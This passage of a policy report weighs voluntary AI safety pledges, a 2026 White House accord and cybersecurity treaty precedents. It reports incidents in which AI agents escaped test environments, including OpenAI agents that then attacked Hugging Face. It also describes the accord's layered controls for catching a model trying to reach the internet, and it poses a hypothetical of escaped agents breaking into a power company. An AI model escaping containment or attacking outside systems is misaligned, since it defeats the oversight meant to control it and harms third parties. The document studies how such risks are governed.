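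The companies also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This is the easiest part of the pledge to check. When METR compiled its list around that deadline, four more companies had joined, making twenty signatories. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework, including ten of the original sixteen. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

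In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still counted the same twelve companies. None of the others had caught up, so missing the deadline evidently had very little consequence for them.

Since then it has become harder to use such a count to judge the Seoul commitments. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A company that publishes its first framework in late 2026 may therefore be complying with California law rather than keeping its Seoul commitment. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that California's choices in carrying out the law will matter well beyond the state. The law also makes it illegal for the companies it covers to ignore their own frameworks, although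 they may still rewrite them if they publish the new version and their reasons.

A published framework may also omit the hardest part of the promise, the conditions under which the company would stop. METR's December 2025 comparison lists the conditions each company gave. Nine of the twelve companies with frameworks said when they would halt plans to deploy a model, and eight said when they would halt development. Only six did both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories had promised not to develop *or* deploy a model whose risks they could not control, so six of twenty is a fairer measure than twelve of twenty of how many had turned the Seoul text into company policy.

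### How the frameworks have changed

Companies have both tightened and loosened their frameworks. In 2025 Google DeepMind added thresholds for harmful manipulation, which cover models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The same year, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, saying it would address persuasion through other policies. xAI replaced a draft with a finished framework that relies heavily on numerical scores.

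In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which is hard to reconcile with what it agreed to in Seoul. It could respond that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, and that a company that sets thresholds nobody expects to cross will never have to pause. The text gives companies enough discretion to permit that argument.

Competition can also loosen a framework without any change to its text. In the passages that METR quotes, Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe. If a careless rival released a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and Meta's next model could do the same, then on a literal reading Meta's model would not uniquely enable the attack. It might therefore fall below the threshold even though it would be just as dangerous.

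OpenAI avoids this problem in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't change the comparison. Google DeepMind similarly measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. Anyone drafting the next set of commitments could easily copy this feature. A company could still relax its safeguards after a rival's release, as OpenAI has reserved the right to do, but it would have to admit that its model was dangerous.

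### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

In October 2023, the Group of Seven published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of talks that Japan had begun in Hiroshima. The code lists eleven actions, such as managing risks, protecting a model's weights and reporting publicly on its abilities. Public reporting would address part of the lack of disclosure that troubled Wang and colleagues. They note that companies did not sign the code in the way they signed some of the national pledges.

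In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary reporting scheme for the code. Participating companies answer the same questions about how they find and manage risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. Thirteen companies promised at the outset to complete the first round. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta and xAI did not make the promise. About twenty organisations had reported by that spring.

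Omissions are more informative when every company receives the same questionnaire. If a company answers nine security questions in detail but skips the one about insiders stealing its model weights, readers can fairly draw a conclusion from the omission that they couldn't if nobody had asked. Repeating the questionnaire could also show when a practice began, which would help distinguish changes caused by a pledge from what companies were already doing.

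Companies in the scheme write their own answers, and nobody checks them against internal records. A developer can describe a thorough review process without mentioning that managers skipped it for the last two releases. The developers most likely to cut corners can also choose not to take part. The scheme is therefore more useful for learning what careful companies regard as good practice than for finding out whether anyone is racing to the bottom.

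### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a national agreement, but like the international ones, it rests on the idea that rivals can restrain themselves if they all promise the same thing. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI.

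The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that models had escaped their test environments, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

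Mascellino gives the fullest description of the accord's four layers of controls and audits. If a model in training starts trying to reach the internet, for example, the company's controls should detect and block the attempt. An internal team checks that the controls work and that engineers fix whatever went wrong. An external auditor then checks independently. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company deals with the problem.

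A company that keeps none of the accord's commitments faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

The accord originally had no deadlines either, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that minimum internal standards must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that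 the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and leave the audit until the following summer.

Trump defended self-regulation by arguing that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) also quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who called the accord a start rather than the last thing the companies would do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said much the same. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports his view that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks also argued that existing security laws would punish negligent companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier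 AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step that leaves questions open.

The strongest argument for the accord is its speed. While Congress is deadlocked over AI, six of the leading developers agreed to outside audits in a single afternoon. Because they agreed together, none has to worry that it alone is paying for auditors while the other five spend the money on chips.

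Critics reply that existing laws apply only after the damage is done. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's own leaders. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the risks. Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, goes further in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

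The accord's main weakness, as critics rightly point out, is that it specifies who should check the controls but lets each company decide how strict its minimum standards are. If one company requires a model to pass 200 tests before its staff may use it and another requires 20, both could pass their audits. If the first company starts losing customers, it can lower its requirement to 20 and still pass. The regular meetings could prevent this by producing a common minimum, but until they do, the accord does little to protect companies from undercutting one another.

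The accord's commitments are also less new than the ceremony suggested. METR had already found in December 2025 that all six companies' frameworks included some plan for oversight. Five of the six had signed the 2023 pledges, and Wang and colleagues found public evidence that outside experts had tested models at all five. Auditing a company's controls is a different and broader job than attacking one of its models, so the accord could still add something. Unlike most earlier pledges, it can also be checked within weeks, by seeing whether each company has an auditor under contract on 31 December.

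### What would show that a pledge changed conduct

The timing of the Seoul frameworks is the best evidence so far that a voluntary commitment changed what companies did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. No law required a framework then, and three large companies are unlikely to have finished such documents independently within about a week of each other. The pledge very probably caused them to publish when they did, and perhaps to publish at all.

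But this is evidence about documents. To show that a framework changed a company's conduct, researchers would have to find a test the company added, or a release it delayed, because of the framework.

All twelve companies that METR found to have a framework in December 2025 had signed the Seoul commitments. Companies that already planned to write a framework may simply have been more willing to sign, so this doesn't establish that signing had a large effect. Signing was also not enough by itself, since eight signatories published no full framework.

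The accord offers a better comparison, at least in principle. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, but they are similar to the signatories in size and resources, and both were in the high-scoring group in 2024. If the six signatories hire auditors by the end of the year and these two don't, the accord would be a plausible reason. But California also passed a law on audit standards in September 2026, according to The News International, so some companies may be hiring auditors with that law in mind. If Microsoft and Amazon hire auditors too, it could mean that the accord made no difference or that it also influenced companies that hadn't signed.

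Evidence from inside the companies would be the most convincing, but there is very little of it. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing, citing company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about its models' security months before the attack on Hugging Face. Executives had pressed for faster testing, and the tests then went ahead without proper security checks. OpenAI had the highest score for keeping its 2023 pledges, but that score measured public documents up to the end of 2024. The two findings therefore don't contradict each other, but they show how little one can learn from such documents about what managers do under pressure.

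Ordinary company records would settle the question. A release calendar would show whether a company planned three weeks of tests but ran only one, and an email might show a manager arguing for the full three weeks because the company had promised them in Seoul. The accord's auditors may soon see such records, but they will report their findings to the company's own board.

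## Precedents from international cooperation on cybersecurity

Governments have been making cybersecurity agreements for 25 years, and researchers can judge some of them by counting attacks rather than policy documents. These agreements also take most of the forms proposed for AI, from binding treaties to company pledges.

### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. According to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), parties must outlaw conduct such as breaking into computers, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. If a man in Lyon attacks a bank in Warsaw through a server he rents in Bucharest, the convention lets Polish investigators ask Romania to have the server's logs preserved at once, before the hosting company deletes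 them.

Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, tested whether the Convention on Cybercrime deters distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Their data cover 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008, and 23 of those countries enforced the convention for at least part of that time. They compared the number of computers attacked in each country, relative to the size of its internet, with and without the convention in force. They controlled for lasting differences between countries, daily worldwide changes, and each country's own trend and domestic cybercrime laws.

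Enforcing the convention cut attacks by at least 11.8 per cent, but the benefit went to countries that agreed to cooperate. Twelve of the 23 countries had made reservations, which are formal statements that a state does not accept part of a treaty. Attacks did not fall in those twelve, according to a summary from HKUST, Hui's university in Hong Kong. In countries without reservations, they fell by up to 68.7 per cent. The reservation that stood out concerned preserving stored data for investigators abroad. The researchers infer that attackers care whether police forces work together across borders.

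Some attackers do think about borders. Hui and colleagues collected posts from a hacker forum, mostly from 2008 to 2011, in which one user recommended going through a proxy, or relay, in another country because the company running it wouldn't have to hand over his address. But when someone asked whether denial-of-service attacks were illegal in Switzerland, another user replied, "No one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter." The Council of Europe acknowledges that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a court decision, so if the convention deters people, it does so even though the risk of punishment is small.

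The effect took time to appear. Converted into percentages, the estimates are that attacks were 19 per cent lower in a country's first year of enforcement, 24 per cent lower in its second, 38 per cent in its third and 67 per cent in its fourth, though few countries had enforced the convention for that long. By calendar year, attacks in enforcing countries were 28 per cent higher in 2004, showed no clear difference in 2005, and were lower from 2006 onwards. The 2004 figure is based on a handful of mostly small countries and probably means little. Still, an evaluation at the end of 2005, four years after the convention opened for signature, would have found no sign that it was working, and most AI agreements are less than four years old.

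The convention may not have caused this fall. A government may ratify it just as it starts to take cybercrime seriously, and the new detectives it hires could deter attackers without any treaty. The comparison with countries that made reservations helps, because they ratified too and saw no such fall, but they may have differed in other ways, such as in police spending. An earlier working paper, *Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), looked at where attacks came from rather than where they landed, and found that joining the convention reduced attacks from a country by roughly 16 to 25 per cent. The two studies share two researchers and cover overlapping years, so this is only modest confirmation.

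### Where the attacks went

HKUST also reports leakage, with attacks rising in countries that did not enforce the convention. Among countries outside the convention, those with more network connections to enforcing countries suffered more attacks, while enforcing countries with more of these connections suffered fewer. This suggests that attackers shifted from enforcing countries to connected countries outside the convention.

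When a treaty shifts attacks from members to outsiders, an effect known as leakage, comparing the two groups overstates the treaty's worldwide benefit. Suppose ten countries each suffer 1,000 attacks a year and five of them join a treaty. Each member then suffers 120 fewer attacks, but 80 of those move to a country outside the treaty. Members now suffer 880 attacks each and outsiders 1,080, a difference of about 19 per cent, but the worldwide total has fallen by only 2 per cent. Hui and colleagues thought that if countries enforced the convention piecemeal, its deterrent effect would be "ambiguous at best".

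The obvious remedy is more members, and the convention had grown to 82 parties by July 2026, including Brazil, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. One reason to join is that large American internet companies consider whether a foreign country is a party when its police ask for a customer's details. Parties send hundreds of thousands of such requests and get an answer in about two-thirds of cases, according to the Council of Europe.

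Still more countries have copied the convention's criminal law. By December 2025, 134 states had updated their laws in line with it, up from 70 in 2013, according to the Council of Europe, which credits its own training programme with some of the increase. Some of those states would have passed such laws anyway. Hui and colleagues' results also suggest that matching laws deter attackers much less when countries refuse to cooperate. Cooperation is spreading more slowly than the laws are. A 2022 protocol would let investigators get some data directly from internet companies in other countries, but by July 2026, 52 states had signed it and only three had ratified it.

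### A second convention, at the United Nations

Russia never joined the Budapest Convention and pressed for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime says it will stay open for signature until 31 December 2026. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. The United States has not signed.

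The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. All three rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also opted out of three articles on sexual offences, and Vietnam said it would carry out the convention on the basis of reciprocity and agreements with other states. Hui and colleagues studied different reservations, but their results are a good reason to look at what countries opt out of when they ratify.

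Governments have not yet agreed on rules of procedure for meetings of the UN Cybercrime Convention, mainly because they disagree about the role of outside organisations, but some are already proposing to extend it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes China's proposal to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Russia's longer list of proposals includes criminal uses of AI, extremism and offences involving "historical content". The European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have asked for evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone creates new offences.

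This dispute shows a risk of seeking a universal AI treaty. Two governments can both call for international rules against dangerous AI when one wants to stop people from using it to make pathogens and the other wants to silence its critics. A treaty broad enough to satisfy both might oblige the first government to help the second prosecute people for what they write.

### The deal between Obama and Xi

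Few governments openly defend cybercriminals, so the Budapest Convention did not ask its members to give up much. The United States and China tried something harder in September 2015, when President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The think tank CFR notes that they also promised to help with each other's cybercrime investigations and set up a hotline. The deal was non-binding and left both countries free to spy for national security.

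At first it seemed to work very well. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state. By Lawfare's reading of FireEye's chart, these groups were compromising 60 to 70 networks a month in 2014 and fewer than ten a month from the autumn of 2015. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

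But FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, the first charges of their kind against officials of a foreign state. Xi was meanwhile bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. FireEye suspected that these reforms, American pressure and public exposure of the hacking all contributed. Its figures also cover 25 other countries, and a promise to the United States can hardly explain a decline across the whole group that began before the promise was made.

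The deal may still have kept the number of Chinese cyberattacks down. In the weeks before the summit, American officials had hinted at sanctions, and an agreement gave China a dignified way to avoid them. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that China made a similar deal with Britain a month later, and that the G20 countries accepted the same norm in November 2015. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some in the Obama administration saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked. If they are right, the indictments and the threat of sanctions deserve at least as much credit as the promise.

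A count of intrusions is also a poor measure of what the hackers took. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. An American official told reporters that the attacks had become fewer but more focused. One careful theft of a chip design could easily cost more than fifty clumsy break-ins. Segal also mentions that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, saw Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly triple in the first seven months of 2016. If so, some of the hackers had changed targets.

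By 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the deal. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, The Washington Times (2018) reported. When prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers that December, the Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* called the alleged hacking a violation of the 2015 commitment. Britain likewise accused China of violating its own deal with Britain and the G20 pledge, according to SecurityWeek.

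Others were less sure whether China had broken the agreement. An article from the think tank CNAS (2018) reported fairly limited evidence of blatant breaches and suggested that the word "knowingly" in the agreement may have encouraged China to hide its role better. Christopher Painter, formerly America's top cyber diplomat, told Inside Cybersecurity that it wasn't clear from an American trade report that China had violated the agreement. He also argued that the United States had given up nothing to get China's promise and could still impose sanctions.

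The 2015 deal is the most relevant cybersecurity case for AI because rivals agreed to give up something that helped them compete. A similar promise not to steal model weights would face an extra problem, because that deal depended on distinguishing commercial secrets from military ones. The distinction is easy enough to draw for a trade secret such as a recipe for white paint, but the weights of a frontier model are valuable to both companies and armies, so a government that stole them could claim it did so for national security.

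### Eleven norms and a power cut

In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, for example, states should not attack infrastructure that another country's public depends on, let others use their territory for such attacks, or attack the teams that respond to cyber emergencies. They should also report software flaws responsibly and help countries that come under attack.

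On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms in the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and over NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide. Russia denies involvement. In 2021, Russia joined every other UN member in reaffirming the norms. Less than a year later, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, an attack on a satellite network disabled modems across Europe. Western governments blamed Russia for that attack as well.

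Defenders of the norms say that they help victims respond to an attack, but do not usually claim that they stop a determined government. If a cyberattack cuts off a country's electricity, that country can say that the attacker broke a rule the attacker had accepted, which makes it easier for allies to condemn the attack together and justify sanctions. The norms also give smaller countries steps to take, such as naming an official whom others can call in an emergency. Governments opened a worldwide directory of these contacts in 2024.

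The second benefit is real, though a country gives up very little by appointing a contact. The first is harder to assess. Countries did condemn the attacks on Ukraine together, but they might have done so without any norms, and the condemnation did not prevent the next attack. There might have been even more attacks without the norms, as their defenders can argue, but if any number of attacks is compatible with the norms working, the number is not evidence that they work.

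AI declarations such as Bletchley's resemble the cybersecurity norms in that nearly everyone can accept them. They have the further handicap that breaches are harder to notice. When hackers turn off the power, the victims know that something has happened, even if it takes years to establish who did it. If a developer skips half of its tests, people outside the company may not notice.

### Sharing certificates under the Common Criteria

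Governments that buy firewalls or smart cards want to know that the products are secure, and manufacturers don't want to prove it separately in every country. Since 1998 a group of governments has dealt with this through the Common Criteria, a standard for testing the security of such products. A manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product, a national agency certifies the result, and the other members recognise the certificate. AI developers would want much the same from mutual recognition of AI tests.

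The standard has seven levels of assurance, from EAL1 to EAL7, each requiring a more thorough evaluation than the last. Until 2014, members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. But a high level could mean little. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but evaluators had tested it against requirements that assumed well-meaning users and only casual attempts to break in. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread worldwide through unpatched Windows 2000 and XP machines. The certificate was valid but didn't cover this kind of attack.

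Manufacturers could also choose their laboratory, and the security researcher Ross Anderson warned in 2001 that they would look for the most lenient evaluator. A national agency oversaw each laboratory, which limited the problem, but a laboratory known for being difficult would still lose business to one known for being quick. An arrangement meant to spread good testing could therefore, in principle, start a race to the bottom among laboratories.

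In 2014 the members, by then 26 countries, reduced the level up to which they recognise each other's certificates to EAL2, unless the evaluation follows a shared list of requirements for that type of product, such as firewalls. Companies, laboratories and governments write these lists together. The United States had pushed for the change. Higher-level evaluations could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The results also depended heavily on the evaluator's judgement, so a buyer couldn't be confident that two EAL4 certificates from different countries meant the same thing. A smaller group of European countries, whose agencies had worked closely together, kept recognising higher levels among themselves.

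The members gave up recognition in 2014 mostly for the evaluations they had the least reason to trust. For AI, however, the evaluations that are hardest to share may be the most important. Two laboratories can run the same 200 questions on a model and compare scores, but it is much harder to compare the work of two experts who each spend a fortnight trying to get the model to help with a cyberattack, since one may be far better at it. Even simple grading caused disagreements in the AI institutes' joint tests. If AI regulators copied the 2014 solution, they would share the standard questions and leave each country to find its own experts, which would save developers less money than they might hope.

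### From secure by design to product law

In April 2023, agencies from seven countries published joint guidance urging software makers to build products that are "secure by design", so that customers don't have to fix them. The AI security guidelines of November 2023 follow the same approach. In May 2024, the US agency CISA turned the idea into a pledge. It had 68 signatories at first and more than 250 by early 2025. The companies promised a good-faith effort to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as eliminating default passwords and getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication.

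The pledge's goals were more specific than most AI commitments, but companies reported their own progress and faced no penalty for making none. It is also hard to know what the pledge added. In October 2023, before the pledge existed, Amazon, one of the signatories, announced that it would start requiring a second proof of identity from the most powerful users of its cloud accounts, a measure the pledge later included.

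The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, replaces such promises with a common rule for nearly every product with software that companies sell in Europe, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They must provide security updates for as long as customers are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. Companies that break the main requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From September 2026, the Act as adopted requires manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Most of its other duties do not start until December 2027.

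Suppose a camera sells for €30, €2 of which covers five years of updates. A manufacturer that keeps a voluntary pledge to provide updates loses customers to one that leaves them out and charges €28, since shoppers can see the price but not the updates. A law that requires updates for every camera sold in Europe removes this disadvantage, wherever the cameras are made. Manufacturers could still cheat, and most are allowed to assess their own products, so the law's effect depends heavily on whether regulators check.

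The Act covers AI when it is part of a product. It applies to a talking toy and to any cloud service the manufacturer built to run the toy's chatbot. It generally does not apply to a chatbot that people use on a website.

Britain turned a small part of a voluntary cybersecurity code into law over about six years. In 2018 the government published a code of practice with thirteen guidelines for connected devices, which ETSI turned into a European standard in 2020. The government then decided that voluntary action wasn't enough, and since April 2024 the law has required manufacturers to follow three of the thirteen guidelines. They may not give every device the same default password, they must tell people how to report flaws, and they must state how long they will provide updates. If ETSI's standard for securing AI, which also grew out of a British code, follows the same timeline, a few of its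 principles might become law around 2030.

Labels put gentler pressure on manufacturers by giving shoppers some information about a product's security. In 2020, Singapore introduced a four-level security label for connected devices. Manufacturers self-declare that they meet the first two levels, while the upper two require laboratory tests. Singapore has since agreed on mutual recognition with Finland, Germany and South Korea.

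Singapore treats a Finnish cybersecurity label as equal to its own third level and a German one as equal to its second. This prevents a manufacturer from getting a high rating in Singapore by first obtaining an easier label abroad. AI regulators could recognise tests in the same way. A country could accept another's test of whether a model is secure against theft, but still run its own test of whether the model helps people build weapons. It is unclear whether labelled devices suffer fewer break-ins, since these schemes mostly count the labels issued.

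### Attackers, competitors and patches

The Budapest Convention has the strongest evidence of these precedents, but it addresses a different kind of problem. Criminals who attack websites are not competing with the governments that try to stop them. If attackers avoid countries that enforce the convention, a country outside it gets more attacks and has a good reason to join. An AI agreement could create the opposite incentive, because a country that stayed outside might attract developers who wanted to avoid the tests. The convention's growth to 82 parties is therefore poor evidence that a demanding AI treaty would also attract members.

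The convention is more useful for protecting AI models than for making them safe. It already treats breaking into a developer's computers to steal model weights as a crime, and it lets investigators in member countries request the evidence from each other. Much of the advice on secure software also applies to the servers that hold a model.

Cybersecurity rules also rely on patches. If researchers find a flaw in a baby monitor, the manufacturer can send out an update that protects most customers once they install it. The Cyber Resilience Act can therefore allow a product on the market and require the manufacturer to keep fixing it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do something similar, for example by adding a filter when users find a way around the safeguards. But the developer can't always be sure that the fix has removed the problem, because the faulty behaviour doesn't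 come from a line of code that an engineer could delete.

If someone has stolen the weights, or the developer has published them, the developer cannot patch every copy. A thief has no reason to install an update that makes the model refuse his questions. Rules for models whose weights could get out therefore need to impose more of their requirements before release, during the weeks of testing that a developer in a hurry most wants to cut.

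## Which countries take part, and what happens outside the agreement

A developer will resist extra weeks of testing much more strongly if a rival in another country doesn't have to do the same. An agreement's value therefore depends heavily on which countries join it.

### Leakage in AI

Leakage, which seems to have pushed some cyberattacks out of countries that enforce the Budapest Convention, could also weaken an AI agreement.

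AI developers could move their work to countries outside the agreement. If five countries required three months of tests before anyone trained a larger model, a company could train the model in a sixth country if it could find enough chips and electricity there.

Customers can move much more easily. If a developer covered by an agreement delays a new model for two months of testing, a law firm that needs a model during that time can buy an untested one from a rival outside the agreement.

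Harm from outside the agreement can also reach the countries that joined. A model trained carelessly in a country outside the agreement can help an attacker break into a hospital's computer systems in a member state, especially if the developer has published the weights. By contrast, a factory that moves abroad to escape a rule on river pollution takes the pollution with it.

### The smallest useful coalition

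The smallest useful coalition is the smallest group whose agreement would remove most of the pressure on developers to lower their standards. A developer worries mainly about its closest rivals, so an agreement with a hundred countries that have no frontier developers does not reduce this pressure. If one rival is a month behind and the next is a year behind, an agreement with the closer rival removes most of the reason to rush.

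The British think tank Chatham House describes the companies that build the models, make the chips and run the cloud services as overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. This is accurate for models, so the smallest useful coalition of model-building countries is those two. Chip production also depends on other countries. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together limit how many advanced chips reach a developer outside an agreement, without China's help.

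Customers are more widely spread than developers. Europe, Japan, India and Canada have few frontier developers between them but many buyers, and they could refuse to buy from careless companies.

A modest rule may work even if only one country adopts it. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind American ones, and an American law requires six weeks of tests before each release. If American companies train their next model while they test the current one, the gap shrinks by six weeks once and then stays at four and a half months. American developers are still ahead, and they no longer have to worry about each other skipping the tests.

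But if each model has to wait until the tests on the last one are finished, a company that releases three models a year loses 18 weeks a year, and the six-month lead is gone within a year and a half. The United States would want China to accept such a rule too, and would certainly want China to join a long pause. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a deeper agreement needs a larger coalition.

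AI developers feel pressure from both foreign and domestic rivals. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who also slowed his company's work that month, focused on domestic rivals, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Both companies slowed down without a treaty, so Chinese competition was not strong enough to prevent a slowdown, though it may well limit how long they can sustain one.

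### Who has joined what

None of the five main texts from 2025 and 2026 in the table has both the United States and China as members.

| Text | Date | Who joined | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| Pax Silica declaration | December 2025 | The United States and a few allies; others later | Yes | No |
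| World AI Cooperation Organization treaty | 16 July 2026 | 29 countries | No | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | No | No |

The February 2025 statement was about making AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but its government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. Since the statement required very little of developers, the two refusals probably made little difference to safety.

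By November 2026, Britain was willing to sign the Paris Declaration. According to the Dutch government, the other eight governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The signatories made three commitments. First, they will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that people can compare them. Second, they accept responsibility according to their roles. Developers, for instance, will disclose known risks and support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Third, they will share information and early warnings about serious incidents, though here they agreed only that it would be worth exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

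They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That promise can only be as demanding as the standards, so it barely constrains a developer whose home government sets none.

Stanciuc notes that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Google's absence is probably the most important for developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI compete with it for the same customers. The terms are so light that its absence hardly matters yet, but it would matter a great deal if the common framework came to require six weeks of tests.

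The Pax Silica declaration is a non-binding agreement on supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign it, and India joined in February 2026. Chatham House describes it as a coalition built on shared interests in secure supplies and economic advantage rather than on democratic values, and mentions the scholar Anton Leicht's view that such a coalition may eventually prove stronger. Pax Silica's members come closer to controlling the supply of advanced chips than the members of any safety agreement do, but they haven't agreed to use that control to make developers more careful.

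### What Trump and Xi wrote down, and what they only said

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Expectations for progress on AI were low before the Washington summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, reports that Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said that China did too.

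The two governments nevertheless stated in writing that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in or by November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House's version and the Chinese State Council's, which are almost identical. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's version still uses "AI". That mismatch is harmless, but a disagreement over what counts as an incident would be more serious.

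The United States and China could well disagree about how to use their AI safety channel. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

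The channel could still be valuable. If an American developer's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Washington could call Beijing within the hour and explain that nobody had ordered an attack, which might prevent retaliation. But the channel would not have stopped the developer from rushing the test.

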